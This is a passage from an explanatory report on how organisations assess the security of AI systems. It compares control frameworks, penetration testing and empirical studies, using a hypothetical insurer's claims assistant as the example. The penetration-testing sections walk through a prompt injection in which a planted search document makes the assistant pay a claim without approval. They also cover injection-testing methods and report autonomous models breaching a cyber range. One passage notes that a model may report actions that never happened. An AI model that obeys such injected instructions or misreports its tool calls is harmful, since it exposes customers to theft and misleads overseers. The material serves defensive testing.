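| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 edition, open to certification | How an organisation governs its AI | Technical detail |
| AI Controls Matrix | Version 1.1, released in 2026 | 247 control objectives in 18 domains, from data centres to model weights | Scenarios in which people lose control of a system |
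| ETSI's AI standard | European standard since December 2025 | 13 principles, from design to disposal | How strong each protection must be |
| OWASP's AISVS | Version 1.0, the stable release | 191 technical requirements in 12 chapters | Governance and methods for assessing risk |
| RAND's levels | Research proposal from 2024 | Theft of weights by increasingly capable attackers | Tampering, outages, and misuse through the normal interface |

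NIST's overlays are the least finished. An overlay adapts a general catalogue to one kind of system, for example by suggesting values for the blanks. Least privilege means that everyone gets only the access they need. In its outline for systems that make predictions, NIST (2026) extends this rule from users to models and data pipelines. NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026, with generative AI next and agents last. However, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, still listed the January outline as its newest document in October. A provider that offers to measure the insurer's assistant against "the NIST AI overlay" is therefore using either an unfinished document about a different kind of AI or its own interpretation.

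The outline also assumes that the organisation already has the controls NIST prescribes for systems of moderate importance. If it lacks them, passing an assessment against the overlay alone would be little evidence that it is secure. NIST has a separate draft on data centres for AI, which was open for comments until September 25, 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft matters mainly to organisations that run or rent such centres.

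The AI Controls Matrix is much broader. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) describes the accompanying questionnaire, auditor guidelines and comparisons with other frameworks as more important than the number of controls. Users select controls by role, such as model provider, application provider or AI customer. One domain has 13 controls for the model itself, including protection of its weights. Security MEA's *CSAI Foundation Advances Efforts to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* reports that an annex on loss of human oversight will follow in phases until December 2027.

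The alliance has compared all 247 objectives with other frameworks. By the alliance's count, ISO/IEC 42001 covers 145 of them fully, 97 partly and 5 not at all. It counts 18 as fully covered, 119 as partly covered and 110 as not covered by NIST's AI risk management framework and its generative AI companion, which are guides to managing risk rather than catalogues of controls. The comparison shows only what the other frameworks lack relative to the matrix, so it can't be used to find gaps in the matrix itself. Full coverage of an objective is also weaker than it sounds, because the control objectives in ISO/IEC 42001 are high-level, according to Bregkou. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't conclude that an auditor has tested 59% of the safeguards in the matrix.

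An AI baseline is seldom enough by itself. For example, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, does not cover 104 of the objectives. By design, it leaves 97 of those, including physical security and personnel matters, to general schemes such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. An assessor who used only AIUC-1 might never ask for the list of people who have left the organization.

The ETSI and OWASP standards differ most in their wording. Where weights could be confidential, ETSI requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether the insurer's storage meets that requirement, so they need to agree beforehand on what counts as proportionate. ETSI refers to companion document TS 104 216 for guidance on evaluation.

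OWASP aims for testable requirements, such as "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Two assessors would probably give the same verdict on this. But rotating credentials every five years would also meet the requirement, so the insurer still has to specify a sensible interval. OWASP assigns each requirement to one of three levels and recommends at least the second for most systems in production. Because the numbering can change between versions, a contract should name both the version and the level.

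RAND defines its security levels by the attackers a system could likely thwart. At the highest level, a system could plausibly thwart most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this. It based the levels largely on interviews with about thirty experts, who agreed closely on the first two levels and much less on the top two. Some thought the third level would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND calls the levels a rough tool, and they are more useful for finding serious shortfalls than for certifying that a company has reached level 4.

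Two later documents extend the scheme. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the top level into an overlay on SP 800-53. Its first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips, and most of the ordinary controls are still to come. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the idea to research know-how, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and controls on the weights store would not prevent such leaks.

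### What the assessment misses

A baseline contains only the controls that its writers thought of. NIST is building its overlays by matching controls to a list of known attacks on AI, so an attack missing from the list leads to no control. A standard can also omit controls for known attacks. When the Cloud Security Alliance compared its matrix with the second-quarter 2026 version of AIUC-1, a standard for agents, it found no equivalent to its control on prompt injection. Assessors who work strictly from a list have no reason to look beyond it, whereas threat modelling at least starts from the particular system.

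A control may also be in place and correctly set up but still fail because nobody knows how to do the job well. Thiergart and colleagues require organisations to screen all outside data for hostile content, but they state that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. An assessor could truthfully mark the screening requirement as satisfied even though a carefully poisoned document would get through. Their draft therefore also requires organisations to isolate new data until automated checks and human reviewers have finished with it.

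Controls that pass individually can fail in combination. Thiergart and colleagues describe this problem in the chips that run AI models, where an attacker could extract data by combining operations that are each authorised. For example, one permitted operation might copy part of the weights into a results file, and another might export the results. The same can happen between departments. The insurer's main weights store and its contract with a backup supplier may both pass every check, while everyone on the supplier's night shift can read the backup copy of the weights.

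This is also why a percentage score is a poor summary. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in another, since each can be an independent route to the weights. An insurer that satisfies 49 of 50 controls scores 98%, but the control it fails may be the one about the shared key. To look for such combinations, the assessor can group the controls by purpose, such as "keep the weights from leaving", and trace whether together they close every route. This is part of an architecture review, so the assessor needs the system's diagrams.

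The organisation also supplies most of the evidence and usually knows when the assessor is coming. Administrators may delete forty old accounts the week before. If the assessor looks only at the current list, every account will be in order. The history of changes would reveal the deletions and show that nobody had been doing the monthly review. Assessors can guard against this by asking for records from before the announcement, choosing the sample themselves, and watching an administrator export the data instead of accepting a screenshot.

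Questionnaires are especially easy to prepare for. The one that accompanies the AI Controls Matrix has 320 questions. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA STAR for AI* programme, a company earns the first level by submitting its own answers, and a stronger version of that level adds automated scoring. The second level requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an outside auditor, but the questionnaire still goes through automated scoring. A customer who sees a second-level listing therefore knows that an outsider has examined how the company manages AI, but not whether anyone has tested its controls, for example by trying an old key.

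### Is it a paper exercise?

Critics of control assessments say that they reward paperwork. A missing policy is the easiest gap to close, so an organisation that wants a clean report writes policies first. The assessor can then mark more statements as satisfied, even though the system is as easy to attack as before. Staff learn to keep whatever records the assessor wants, which takes time they would have spent on repairs.

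According to NIST's manual, the purpose of a control assessment is to verify that controls meet their goals, not to complete checklists, generate simple pass-fail results or produce paperwork for an audit. NIST presents its procedures as a starting point, which assessors should adapt to the organisation.

The reply describes how NIST wants people to use the method, but the method does not require them to use it that way. The assessor still gives each statement one of two verdicts, and may reach "satisfied" from documents alone. In the insurer's case, an assessor who had stopped at the access policy would have found a clear 24-hour limit and moved on. The objection holds for assessments based only on documents, which are cheaper to carry out and easier to sell.

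Some paperwork is useful because the record is itself a safeguard. For example, ETSI recommends keeping a record of the pages used for training, which lets developers check whether their model learned from a page that is later reported as poisoned. Without that record, an organisation may have to discard the model or keep using it without knowing. An assessor can test this kind of control by reading the record, provided they pick a few pages and try to trace them. A policy on departing staff is different, because the protection comes from administrators disabling logins and replacing keys. If the evidence for such controls consists almost entirely of policies and interviews, the assessor has learned little beyond what the organisation intends to do.

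## Penetration test: attacking one environment within agreed limits

Penetration testers find out what an attacker can do by trying it. If two testers spend two weeks trying to get money out of the insurer's assistant, their best evidence is a payment that went through without approval. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the test as a way to gain assurance in a system's security by trying to breach it with an adversary's tools and techniques. NIST's 2014 manual is more cautious, treating the test as a way to understand a system better, uncover weaknesses and estimate how much effort an attacker would need, rather than to verify the safeguards.

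The testers' findings depend heavily on which environment, or running copy of the system, they attack and on what the client allows them to do.

### Agreeing on the limits

Scarfone and colleagues divide a test into four phases: planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the client and the testers set the goals and rules and management approves them in writing, but no testing takes place yet.

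NIST lists six elements that the scope of a test must contain as a minimum. The insurer could fill them in like this:

| Element | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | The staging copy of the claims assistant, with a named model version, system prompt and list of tools |
| Attack surface | The claims mailbox, attachments, the search index, the payment tool's interface and the staff login page, but not the office building |
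| Simulated attacker | A claimant with an ordinary customer account |
| Objectives | Trigger a payment above €500 without an employee's approval; read another customer's file |
| Level of effort | Two testers for ten working days, with up to €1,000 for use of the model |
| Rules of engagement | No flooding of the mailbox; no copying of real customers' data; stop and telephone the engineer on duty if anything breaks |

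A small change to one entry can alter the result. If the simulated attacker were a contractor, the testers would start with a staff login and might never send an e-mail. If the only objective were to make the assistant reveal its system prompt, they could succeed on the first morning without learning whether anyone can steal money.

The level of effort affects how the report should be read as well as the price. NIST uses the effort testers needed as an indicator of how well the system resists attack. The insurer should therefore ask when each attack succeeded, because the report would list a first unauthorised payment as one severe finding whether it came after three hours or nine days.

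NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024) tells customers to prepare for a test by handing over their security procedures and architecture documents, warning of anything that could affect testing, agreeing on a realistic amount of time, and planning how to keep the business running. Customers also have to set up test accounts and name staff whom the testers can reach throughout. If the accounts are not ready on Monday, the insurer may pay for two days in which the testers can do little.

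Suppliers must also agree to the test. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the UK government's guidance for its digital services, requires explicit consent from any third party whose software the testers will examine. If an insurer rents its model from a supplier, the test will send hostile text to that supplier's service. A supplier that has not heard about the test may mistake it for abuse and suspend the insurer's account.

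### From discovery to retest

In the discovery phase, the testers look for computers and services they can reach, collect their names and version numbers, and check these against databases of known vulnerabilities. For the assistant, they also work out which kinds of text reach the model and which tools it can call. If there has been an architecture review, it saves them much of this work.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. Scarfone and colleagues draw this phase as a loop because a successful attack often gives the testers access to something new, which they then have to explore. In most tests, they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single weakness would.

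At the insurer, an error message in one of the assistant's replies might contain the internal address of the search service. The testers find that any logged-in customer can reach this address, and that the service accepts new documents without checking who sent them. They add a document that looks like part of the policy terms. While handling an ordinary claim, the assistant retrieves the document, follows an instruction in it and sends a request to the payment tool, which makes the payment. An engineer who saw only the error message might have rated it as trivial.

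The testers should stop as soon as they have shown that an attack is possible. For example, one payment of €501 to a test account is enough proof. Scarfone and colleagues note that a test can end just before an action that would cause damage.

Reporting runs alongside the other phases because the testers have to record their work as they do it. NIST expects a reproducible log of all activities, an account of how the testers combined vulnerabilities into attacks, and possible remedies. A language model's behavior is harder to reproduce than a web server's because the same input may produce a different output. The log therefore needs the exact input, the model version and settings, the documents that the search returned, the resulting tool calls, and the numbers of successful and failed attempts. A finding that the assistant paid an unapproved claim in 4 of 20 attempts is much more useful to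 the engineers than one that leaves out the count.

After the engineers have fixed the flaws, the testers attack again. They need to try each attack more than once. If an attack used to work 20% of the time, five attempts in a row would fail with a probability of 0.8^5, or 33%, even if nobody had changed anything. It takes 14 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%. If the fix is a filter, the testers should also try new wordings. If it is a check inside the payment tool, they can instead send the tool a forbidden request directly, and a few attempts are enough.

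Under the NCSC's buyer's guide, the customer is responsible for checking that the testers have removed whatever they left behind, as far as possible. In an ordinary system, the leftovers are accounts and programs. At the insurer, they also include hostile documents in the search index and anything the assistant stored in its memory during the test, since either could set off the same attack months later.

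NIST suggests considering a test before a new system goes into operation, after important changes to its environment, and when someone discovers a relevant new type of attack. Scarfone and colleagues wrote in 2008 that one test a year may be enough, given the cost and the risk. Annual testing suits a slowly changing network better than an assistant whose model, prompt and tools may all change between tests.

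### How much the testers know, and where they start

In a black-box test of the assistant, the testers have only the claims mailbox and the insurer's public website. In a gray-box test, they might also have the architecture diagram and a list of the assistant's tools. In a white-box test, they have the source code, the system prompt, the access rights of every account and the logs.

Jisc, which runs the network for UK universities, recommends in *Penetration testing* that most organisations give testers full information. Clients pay for the testers' time, and days spent reconstructing a diagram the client already has leave fewer days for attacks.

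NIST's two descriptions of the method differ on how much the testers should know about the system. In the 2014 manual, testers work with the documents that the simulated attacker would probably have. In the current catalogue of controls, as reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, a standard method begins with an analysis based on full knowledge of the system, and the testers then try to exploit the weaknesses they found. The insurer can get most of the benefit of both by giving the testers full information and asking them to state, for each finding, which inside information the attack needed and how an outsider could have obtained it.

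A tester's knowledge of a system is separate from their access to it. A tester who has read all the source code may still attack from outside with nothing but an e-mail address. Scarfone and colleagues distinguish outsider scenarios, where testers start beyond the firewall, from insider scenarios, where they start on the internal network with some level of access. If a client orders both, the outside test usually comes first. Starting inside makes sense when the client assumes somebody will eventually get in, perhaps through a stolen laptop, and wants to know how far that person would get.

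### Staging or production

Staging is a copy of the system in which engineers try out changes. Production is the copy that customers use. A test in production reveals the most about the risk to customers, but Scarfone and colleagues warn that real attacks on live systems can damage them or make them unusable, and that even experienced testers cannot eliminate this risk. A successful attack on an assistant that can pay claims and send letters may also be impossible to undo.

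The two copies are rarely as similar as their owners believe.

| What differs | Staging at the insurer | Production at the insurer | How a staging test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Twenty invented customers | Real files going back ten years | A leak between customers may never show up |
| Permissions | The service account can only read claims | It can read and pay them | The testers underrate what an injection can do |
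| Connected tools | An imitation payment tool that always answers "paid" | The real tool, with its own limits | The testers report payments that the real tool would refuse |
| Filters | Switched off so that engineers can see raw output | Switched on | Some attacks work only in staging |
| Monitoring | None | Alarms that reach a security team | The test cannot show whether anyone would notice |

Missing filters in the tested copy make the system look weaker than it is, and narrow permissions make it look stronger. Before the test, the insurer can export and compare the settings of both copies, which may take an afternoon and sometimes reveals a security gap before testing starts. It can then correct the differences that matter or record them in the scope statement.

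A common compromise is to do most of the work in staging and repeat a few attacks in production under close supervision. For example, the testers could use two customer files created for the test and a bank account belonging to the insurer, and try to trigger a payment one euro above the limit. UK government guidance tells services to have an outside test before they enter public beta or handle real users' data. At that point the production environment exists but has no customers yet, so the testers can attack it much more freely.

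### What an AI system adds

Much of the test concerns ordinary software. The assistant has a login page, a web interface and a database, and all of them can have the common weaknesses listed by Scarfone and colleagues, starting with misconfigured settings. The testers might change the claim number in a request and receive somebody else's claim, without involving the model. The list also covers software that fails to check its input, which here includes the model's output. If the assistant writes part of a database query, the testers have to check what happens when that part contains a command.

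To test for *prompt injection*, the testers place an instruction in every channel through which outside text reaches the model, such as e-mails, attachments, search results and the output of other tools. The instruction is to do something harmless and easy to recognise, such as adding a certain reference number to the file. They then check the tool logs for that action. The assistant's reply is poor evidence, because the model may write a refusal after it has already called the tool, or report an action that never took place.

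Besides testing whether the model can be misled, the testers examine the tools without it. They send requests to the payment tool from the assistant's service account, as an attacker who fully controlled the model's output would. They check whether the tool accepts ten payments of €499, or a bank account that isn't in the customer's file. These tests give the same result every time and take very little effort, whereas an injection may need hundreds of attempts to reach the payment tool.

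*Leakage between users* often originates in retrieval, the step in which software searches a shared index and passes the results to the model. Testers create two customers and put an invented fact in one customer's file, such as an operation in a hospital that does not exist. They then log in as the other customer and ask questions related to it. Any trace of the hospital in the answers proves a leak. They should also check what the search returned. If the file reached the model but was left out of the answer, the customers' data is separated only by how the model responds, and another question may reveal it. The same problem arises between companies that share one service. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide*, from a US scheme for assessing cloud services used by public bodies, has a separate attack path for moving from one customer organisation to another.

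With agents, it may also be unclear who is acting. In MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies' 'Most Dangerous Insider Threat,' Experts Warn*, an executive of the security company Appgate names three gaps in current deployments: agents lack their own identities, their actions are hard to see, and there is no quick way to disable one that an attacker has taken over. He sells products in this area and gives no figures, but all three gaps are easy to test for. After an attack, the testers can time how long the insurer takes to identify the responsible agent from the logs and switch it off.

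### An attack that works one time in a hundred

If a manipulation works in 1% of independent attempts, testers who try it 100 times have about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing it work. An attacker who tries it 1,000 times has a more than 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can make more attempts because they can leave a program running for a month, while the testers have ten days.

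The 37% figure is optimistic because real attempts are seldom independent. In an extreme case, one wording in a hundred always works and the rest never do, so the average success rate is still 1%. Testers who pick one wording at random and send it 100 times have a 99% chance of missing the flaw, because they have in effect made only one attempt.

Let *P* be the success rate of a randomly chosen wording and *p* the average of *P* over all wordings. If the testers send one randomly chosen wording *n* times, the probability that every attempt fails is the average of (1 − *P*)^*n*. If they instead send *n* independently chosen wordings once each, the probability is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Because (1 − *P*)^*n* is a convex function of *P*, the first probability is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the wordings have different success rates and *n* is more than one. A hundred different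 attacks are therefore more likely to find a weakness than ten attacks repeated ten times each. Repetition becomes useful once an attack has worked and the testers want to know how often it does.

Attempts can also influence one another. An assistant with a memory may carry text from the third attempt into the fourth, and a filter may block a sender after several suspicious messages, so the remaining attempts test only the block. Testers who want reliable numbers have to reset the memory between attempts and check that each message reached the model.

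Real attackers do better than a fixed list of prompts because they learn from failures. Suppose an attack on the insurer has to pass three stages: the attachment filter must let the document through, the model must follow the instruction, and the payment tool must accept the request. At each stage the attacker has ten options, and the same one works regardless of the choices at the other stages. An attacker who sees only whether money arrives has to search 1,000 combinations, which takes about 500 attempts on average. If the attacker can also see which stage stopped each attempt, they can solve the stages one at a time and need at most 30 attempts.

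This is another reason to give testers the logs. An outside attacker usually gets less feedback than the logs provide, but rarely gets none, because error messages, delays and the wording of replies all reveal something. A test that uses a fixed list of prompts ignores this feedback. The prompts may also be public, in which case the model's developer may have trained the model to refuse exactly those. A score of 500 blocked prompts out of 500 would then mainly reflect which prompts were on the list.

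The insurer can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. If it suspends a customer account after 20 suspicious messages, a manipulation with a 1% success rate has only an 18% chance of working before the suspension. But an attacker with fifty accounts again has 1,000 attempts, so the testers should check how hard it is to open a new account.

### Scans, threat-led exercises and red teaming

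A *vulnerability scan* automatically compares software versions and settings with a list of known flaws. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners raise many false alarms and miss some flaws. Scans identify possible weaknesses, which penetration testers confirm by exploiting them. NIST's penetration testing control, quoted in Open Security Architecture's *CA-08 Penetration Testing*, describes this testing as going beyond scanning and requires testers with demonstrable skills.

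By this standard, a program that sends a fixed list of malicious prompts to a model is a scanner. The insurer can run it cheaply after every change of model, so it is a good supplement to a penetration test. A provider who runs only a scanner and sells the results as a penetration test has skipped the loop in the attack phase, in which testers use one success to look for the next.

In a *threat-led exercise*, the testers use intelligence about a particular adversary, such as a criminal group known for attacking insurers, to imitate its methods. These exercises are common in finance and often take place in production. They are partly meant to test whether the security team notices the attack and how it responds, so usually only a few people know beforehand. The testers follow one plausible route to the goal and may pass over many other flaws.

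The term *red teaming* causes the most confusion. In traditional security it means imitating an adversary, much as in a threat-led exercise. AI developers also use it for probing a model for harmful behaviour, which need not involve a break-in. The second kind of red team might get the assistant to insult a claimant, explain how to fake a water leak, or treat customers differently according to their surnames. The insurer would want to know about all of these, but it would still not know whether a claimant can pay himself €40,000. Conversely, if engineers put a sound limit into the payment tool, the assistant may be just as likely to insult people as before. A client who wants both kinds of testing should order both and check that the team has people who can do each.

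### How AI is changing the work

CREST, an industry body that accredits testing firms, received survey responses from 62 providers in 19 countries (Jones, 2026, *CREST Research*). Of these, 69% used AI in penetration testing, mostly for text-heavy work such as drafting reports and summarising data. The savings do not necessarily reach the client, because someone has to check the output and many firms use the time they gain for deeper or broader testing.

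CREST's survey of November 2026 covers 26 providers of threat-led tests, with a focus on finance. Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* reports that 81% had moved beyond experimenting with AI, and 65% expected it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing allowed AI to do it, while one commercial provider said it did. These numbers are small, and the firms are describing their own practice. 92% thought that a provider needs the client's explicit approval before it submits client information to an outside AI service, so clients who have never been asked for approval may want to raise this with their provider.

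CREST has also introduced an optional accreditation for "AI-enabled penetration testing", which ten providers had received by early September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* explains that the accreditation covers how responsibly a firm uses AI in its own services. It does not show that the firm knows how to test an AI system.

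On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models, working without a human in charge, had broken into its hardest cyber range in every completed run. Cyber ranges are simulated networks built for attack exercises. This one imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for office work, administration and research, and AISI had planted no route through it. The models' only guidance was to obtain a credential that gives administrative control of the research network's Windows systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

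Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. By the same arithmetic as before, applied in reverse, this result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, which would still worry a defender. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

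The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. The computers ran automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded. Some Windows defences were off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to get to, although they still had no login credentials. The test was therefore more like an attack by an insider than one from outside the network. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

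The security firm Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model got full marks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52% in evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also failed against fully hardened targets. An attentive security team might therefore have made a large difference in AISI's range, but nobody has yet measured how large.

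Older benchmarks need more caution. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and concluded that tests modelled on hacking contests tend to overstate what AI can do in real networks. In one benchmark it lists, researchers found 71 cases in which models had memorised solutions, and success fell by 29% once they removed those cases. Memorisation is less likely to explain AISI's result, since its network had no planted route that a model could have memorised.

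For the insurer, the $168 mainly affects how to interpret estimates of the effort an attack would take. It covers only the use of the model, not the planning, supervision and reporting that a client needs, so it is not the future price of a penetration test. But a 2024 report may have rated a weakness as minor because an expert would need three weeks to exploit it. That estimate could have been correct then and may now be far too high. The NCSC advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and expects openly available models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

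Testers who keep a human in charge, as nearly all in CREST's survey do, also work more slowly than such an attacker. The oversight is justified because an agent that misreads the scope can attack the wrong company, and AISI has itself had to investigate unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during testing. But if the insurer's testers wait two hours for approval before each step, the security team gets time it would not have in a real attack. CREST recommends documenting such changes to the testing conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions.

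## What studies and published reviews say about which flaws each method finds

Researchers can measure how much security methods overlap by applying several to the same software and comparing the flaws each finds. The best comparisons of this kind used ordinary software and are several years old. For AI systems, the evidence is mostly reports that security firms wrote for clients and published with their permission.

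### Four methods on the same software

Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, compared four methods of finding flaws in OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. In planned manual testing, they wrote 131 test cases from OWASP's security standard for web applications and worked through them. In exploratory manual testing, which is closest to a penetration test, 62 students attacked the system however they liked. For the third method, two automated attack tools sent hostile input to the running system, and for the fourth, two code analysis tools searched the source code for suspicious patterns.

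| Method | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Flaws no other method found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Code analysis tools | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

The hourly rates are averages over 12 student teams. Together, the four methods found 1,033 different flaws, of which 1,003 (97%) were found by only one method. The only flaw that all four methods found was that error pages gave visitors sensitive details about the system.

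The 97% is mostly due to the code analysis tools, and more than four fifths of what they found was less severe. For example, 233 of their findings were functions that did not sufficiently restrict the web requests they accepted. Without these tools, 211 flaws remain, all found by attacking the running system. Still, only 30 of those (14%) were found by more than one method.

The methods find different flaws partly because they work on different material. A code analysis tool can detect that a function may leave a database connection open after an error, while an outside tester would have to trigger that error by luck. A tester can type a short script into a patient's record, reopen the page and see whether the script runs. The students found 100 flaws of this type. They also found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws, in which ordinary software runs part of a user's input as a command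 or script.

Planned testing found only 11 flaws that the other methods missed, but it found at least one flaw in each of the nine categories of web weakness within the study's scope. The other methods each found flaws in seven categories.

Two tools of the same kind can differ as much as two methods. One code analysis tool found 598 flaws and a second found 235, with only 10 in common. All 58 injection flaws that code analysis found came from the second tool. A client offered "a code scan" should therefore ask which tool the provider uses and what it looks for.

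### Why an earlier study ranked the methods differently

Elder and colleagues repeated earlier work that had used smaller medical-records systems. In *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, Austin, Holmgreen and Williams (2013) added a third system to a 2011 comparison of two. They also concluded that no single method is enough, but they ranked planned manual testing above exploratory manual testing, the reverse of Elder and colleagues' ranking. Across the three systems, planned testing found 136 flaws and exploratory testing found 13.

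The number of testers explains much of the difference. In the earlier work, one person explored a system called Tolven eCHR for 15 hours and found no flaws, and another explored PatientOS for 14 hours and found one. Elder and colleagues had 62 testers, who found about three flaws each.

The planned tests also covered different topics. In the earlier work, 58 of the 137 test cases for each system concerned logging, as did 99 of the 136 flaws. Elder and colleagues had only five test cases on logging and found three logging flaws. Testers who work from a list mostly find the flaws it covers, just as gap assessors depend on their baseline.

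Austin and colleagues also separated design flaws, such as a missing login check, from coding errors. Planned manual testing found the most design flaws and code analysis the most coding errors. So a tester can find a design flaw in a running system without studying a diagram. But the comparison didn't include an architecture review, so we don't know whether one would have found more.

Comparisons of such numbers need to distinguish alerts from flaws, because many alerts can be false and several correct ones can point to the same flaw. One of the attack tools that Elder and colleagues used raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. A single type of check caused 2,484 of these false alerts. The two attack tools together raised 787 correct alerts, but these pointed to only 23 different flaws. A provider that hands over raw scanner output can therefore greatly overstate the number of problems.

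None of this software contained a language model, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison on an AI application, where the percentages may be quite different. For example, a code analysis tool can't find a successful prompt injection by reading the source code, but it may find a payment tool that fails to check its input.

Both studies also left out control reviews. Elder and colleagues define a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware. Under that definition, a hospital's failure to cancel former employees' accounts would not have counted as a flaw, even if an intruder could easily have used them.

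### Ten professionals on one network

Penetration testers also differ from one another. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a large university's computer science network. The network had about 8,000 computers and other devices, and was ordinary IT rather than an AI system. Each tester received the same instructions and an account with student permissions, and worked for up to ten hours.

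Each of the ten testers reported between 3 and 13 valid findings. Together they found 49 different flaws, so even the most productive testers found only about a quarter of them. Most testers found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

The testers submitted 69 valid reports in total. Eight people found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control device, and six found a flaw in a server's management page. That leaves 55 reports for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 flaws had only one finder. Two of the ten testers picked at random would have had about one finding in common on average.

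The ten testers' list of 49 flaws was probably far from complete. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses the share of reports that describe something seen only once as the chance that the next report will describe something new. Here that share is at least 39/69, or 57%, so a valid finding from an eleventh tester of similar skill would more likely than not have been a flaw that none of the first ten had reported. The estimate is rough because testers do not sample flaws at random.

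Each of the ten testers nevertheless found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system or an administrator's rights. Any of them could have told the university that an intruder with a student account could do serious damage, but could not have given it a nearly complete list of what to repair. A client who hires one tester and fixes everything in the report can therefore still have flaws that the tester missed.

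The spread would probably be smaller on a smaller target. Ten hours is very little time for 8,000 machines, and most penetration tests last one to two weeks. Two testers with ten days for the insurer's assistant would be more likely to try the same entry points. Even so, they might have few successful prompt injections in common, because a prompt injection can be worded in so many ways.

Lin and colleagues also ran several AI agents on the network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. The better version ranked second overall, and nine of its 11 submissions were valid. It used models that are now well over a year old, so its rank is weak evidence of how current agents would perform, especially after this month's cyber-range result. The differences between what people and agents found are more interesting.

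Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its management page. The human testers gave up when their browsers failed, while the agents used a command-line program that could skip the check that had stopped the browsers. But the agents had trouble with graphical interfaces, so they missed a remote-control flaw that eight people found. They reported minor configuration errors on that device and moved on.

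The researchers then gave one version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint, but only one of the four when the hint was just the machine's name. Its main difficulty seems to have been knowing where to look, which a tester can learn in advance from an architecture review. However, the researchers made only one attempt at each level, so the result is suggestive at best.

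The test was also easier than a real attack because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked.

### Two firms review the same AI service

WhatsApp's Private Processing service lets a language model summarise a user's messages while hiding them from everyone else, including Meta, which owns WhatsApp and runs the servers. The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts so that the host machine cannot read it. Before sending any messages, the app uses a check called attestation to get cryptographic evidence of what software the virtual machine is running.

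Trail of Bits and NCC Group both reviewed WhatsApp's Private Processing service before launch, in the first half of 2025. Trail of Bits' report is Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, and NCC Group's is Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), *Security and Privacy Assessment*.

| | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
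|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 engineer-weeks, about 60 working days | 115 person-days |
| Main work | 2 weeks on the design, 6 on the infrastructure, 4 on the application's code | Mostly reading source code, plus design review and threat modelling |
| Live testing | Virtual machines on genuine and altered host software; automated random input | Some, in development environments |
| Findings | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 21 |
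| After repairs | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Left out | Physical attacks, suppliers' software, planned features, a full analysis of the software that runs the models | Suppliers' services and procedures, outside code libraries |

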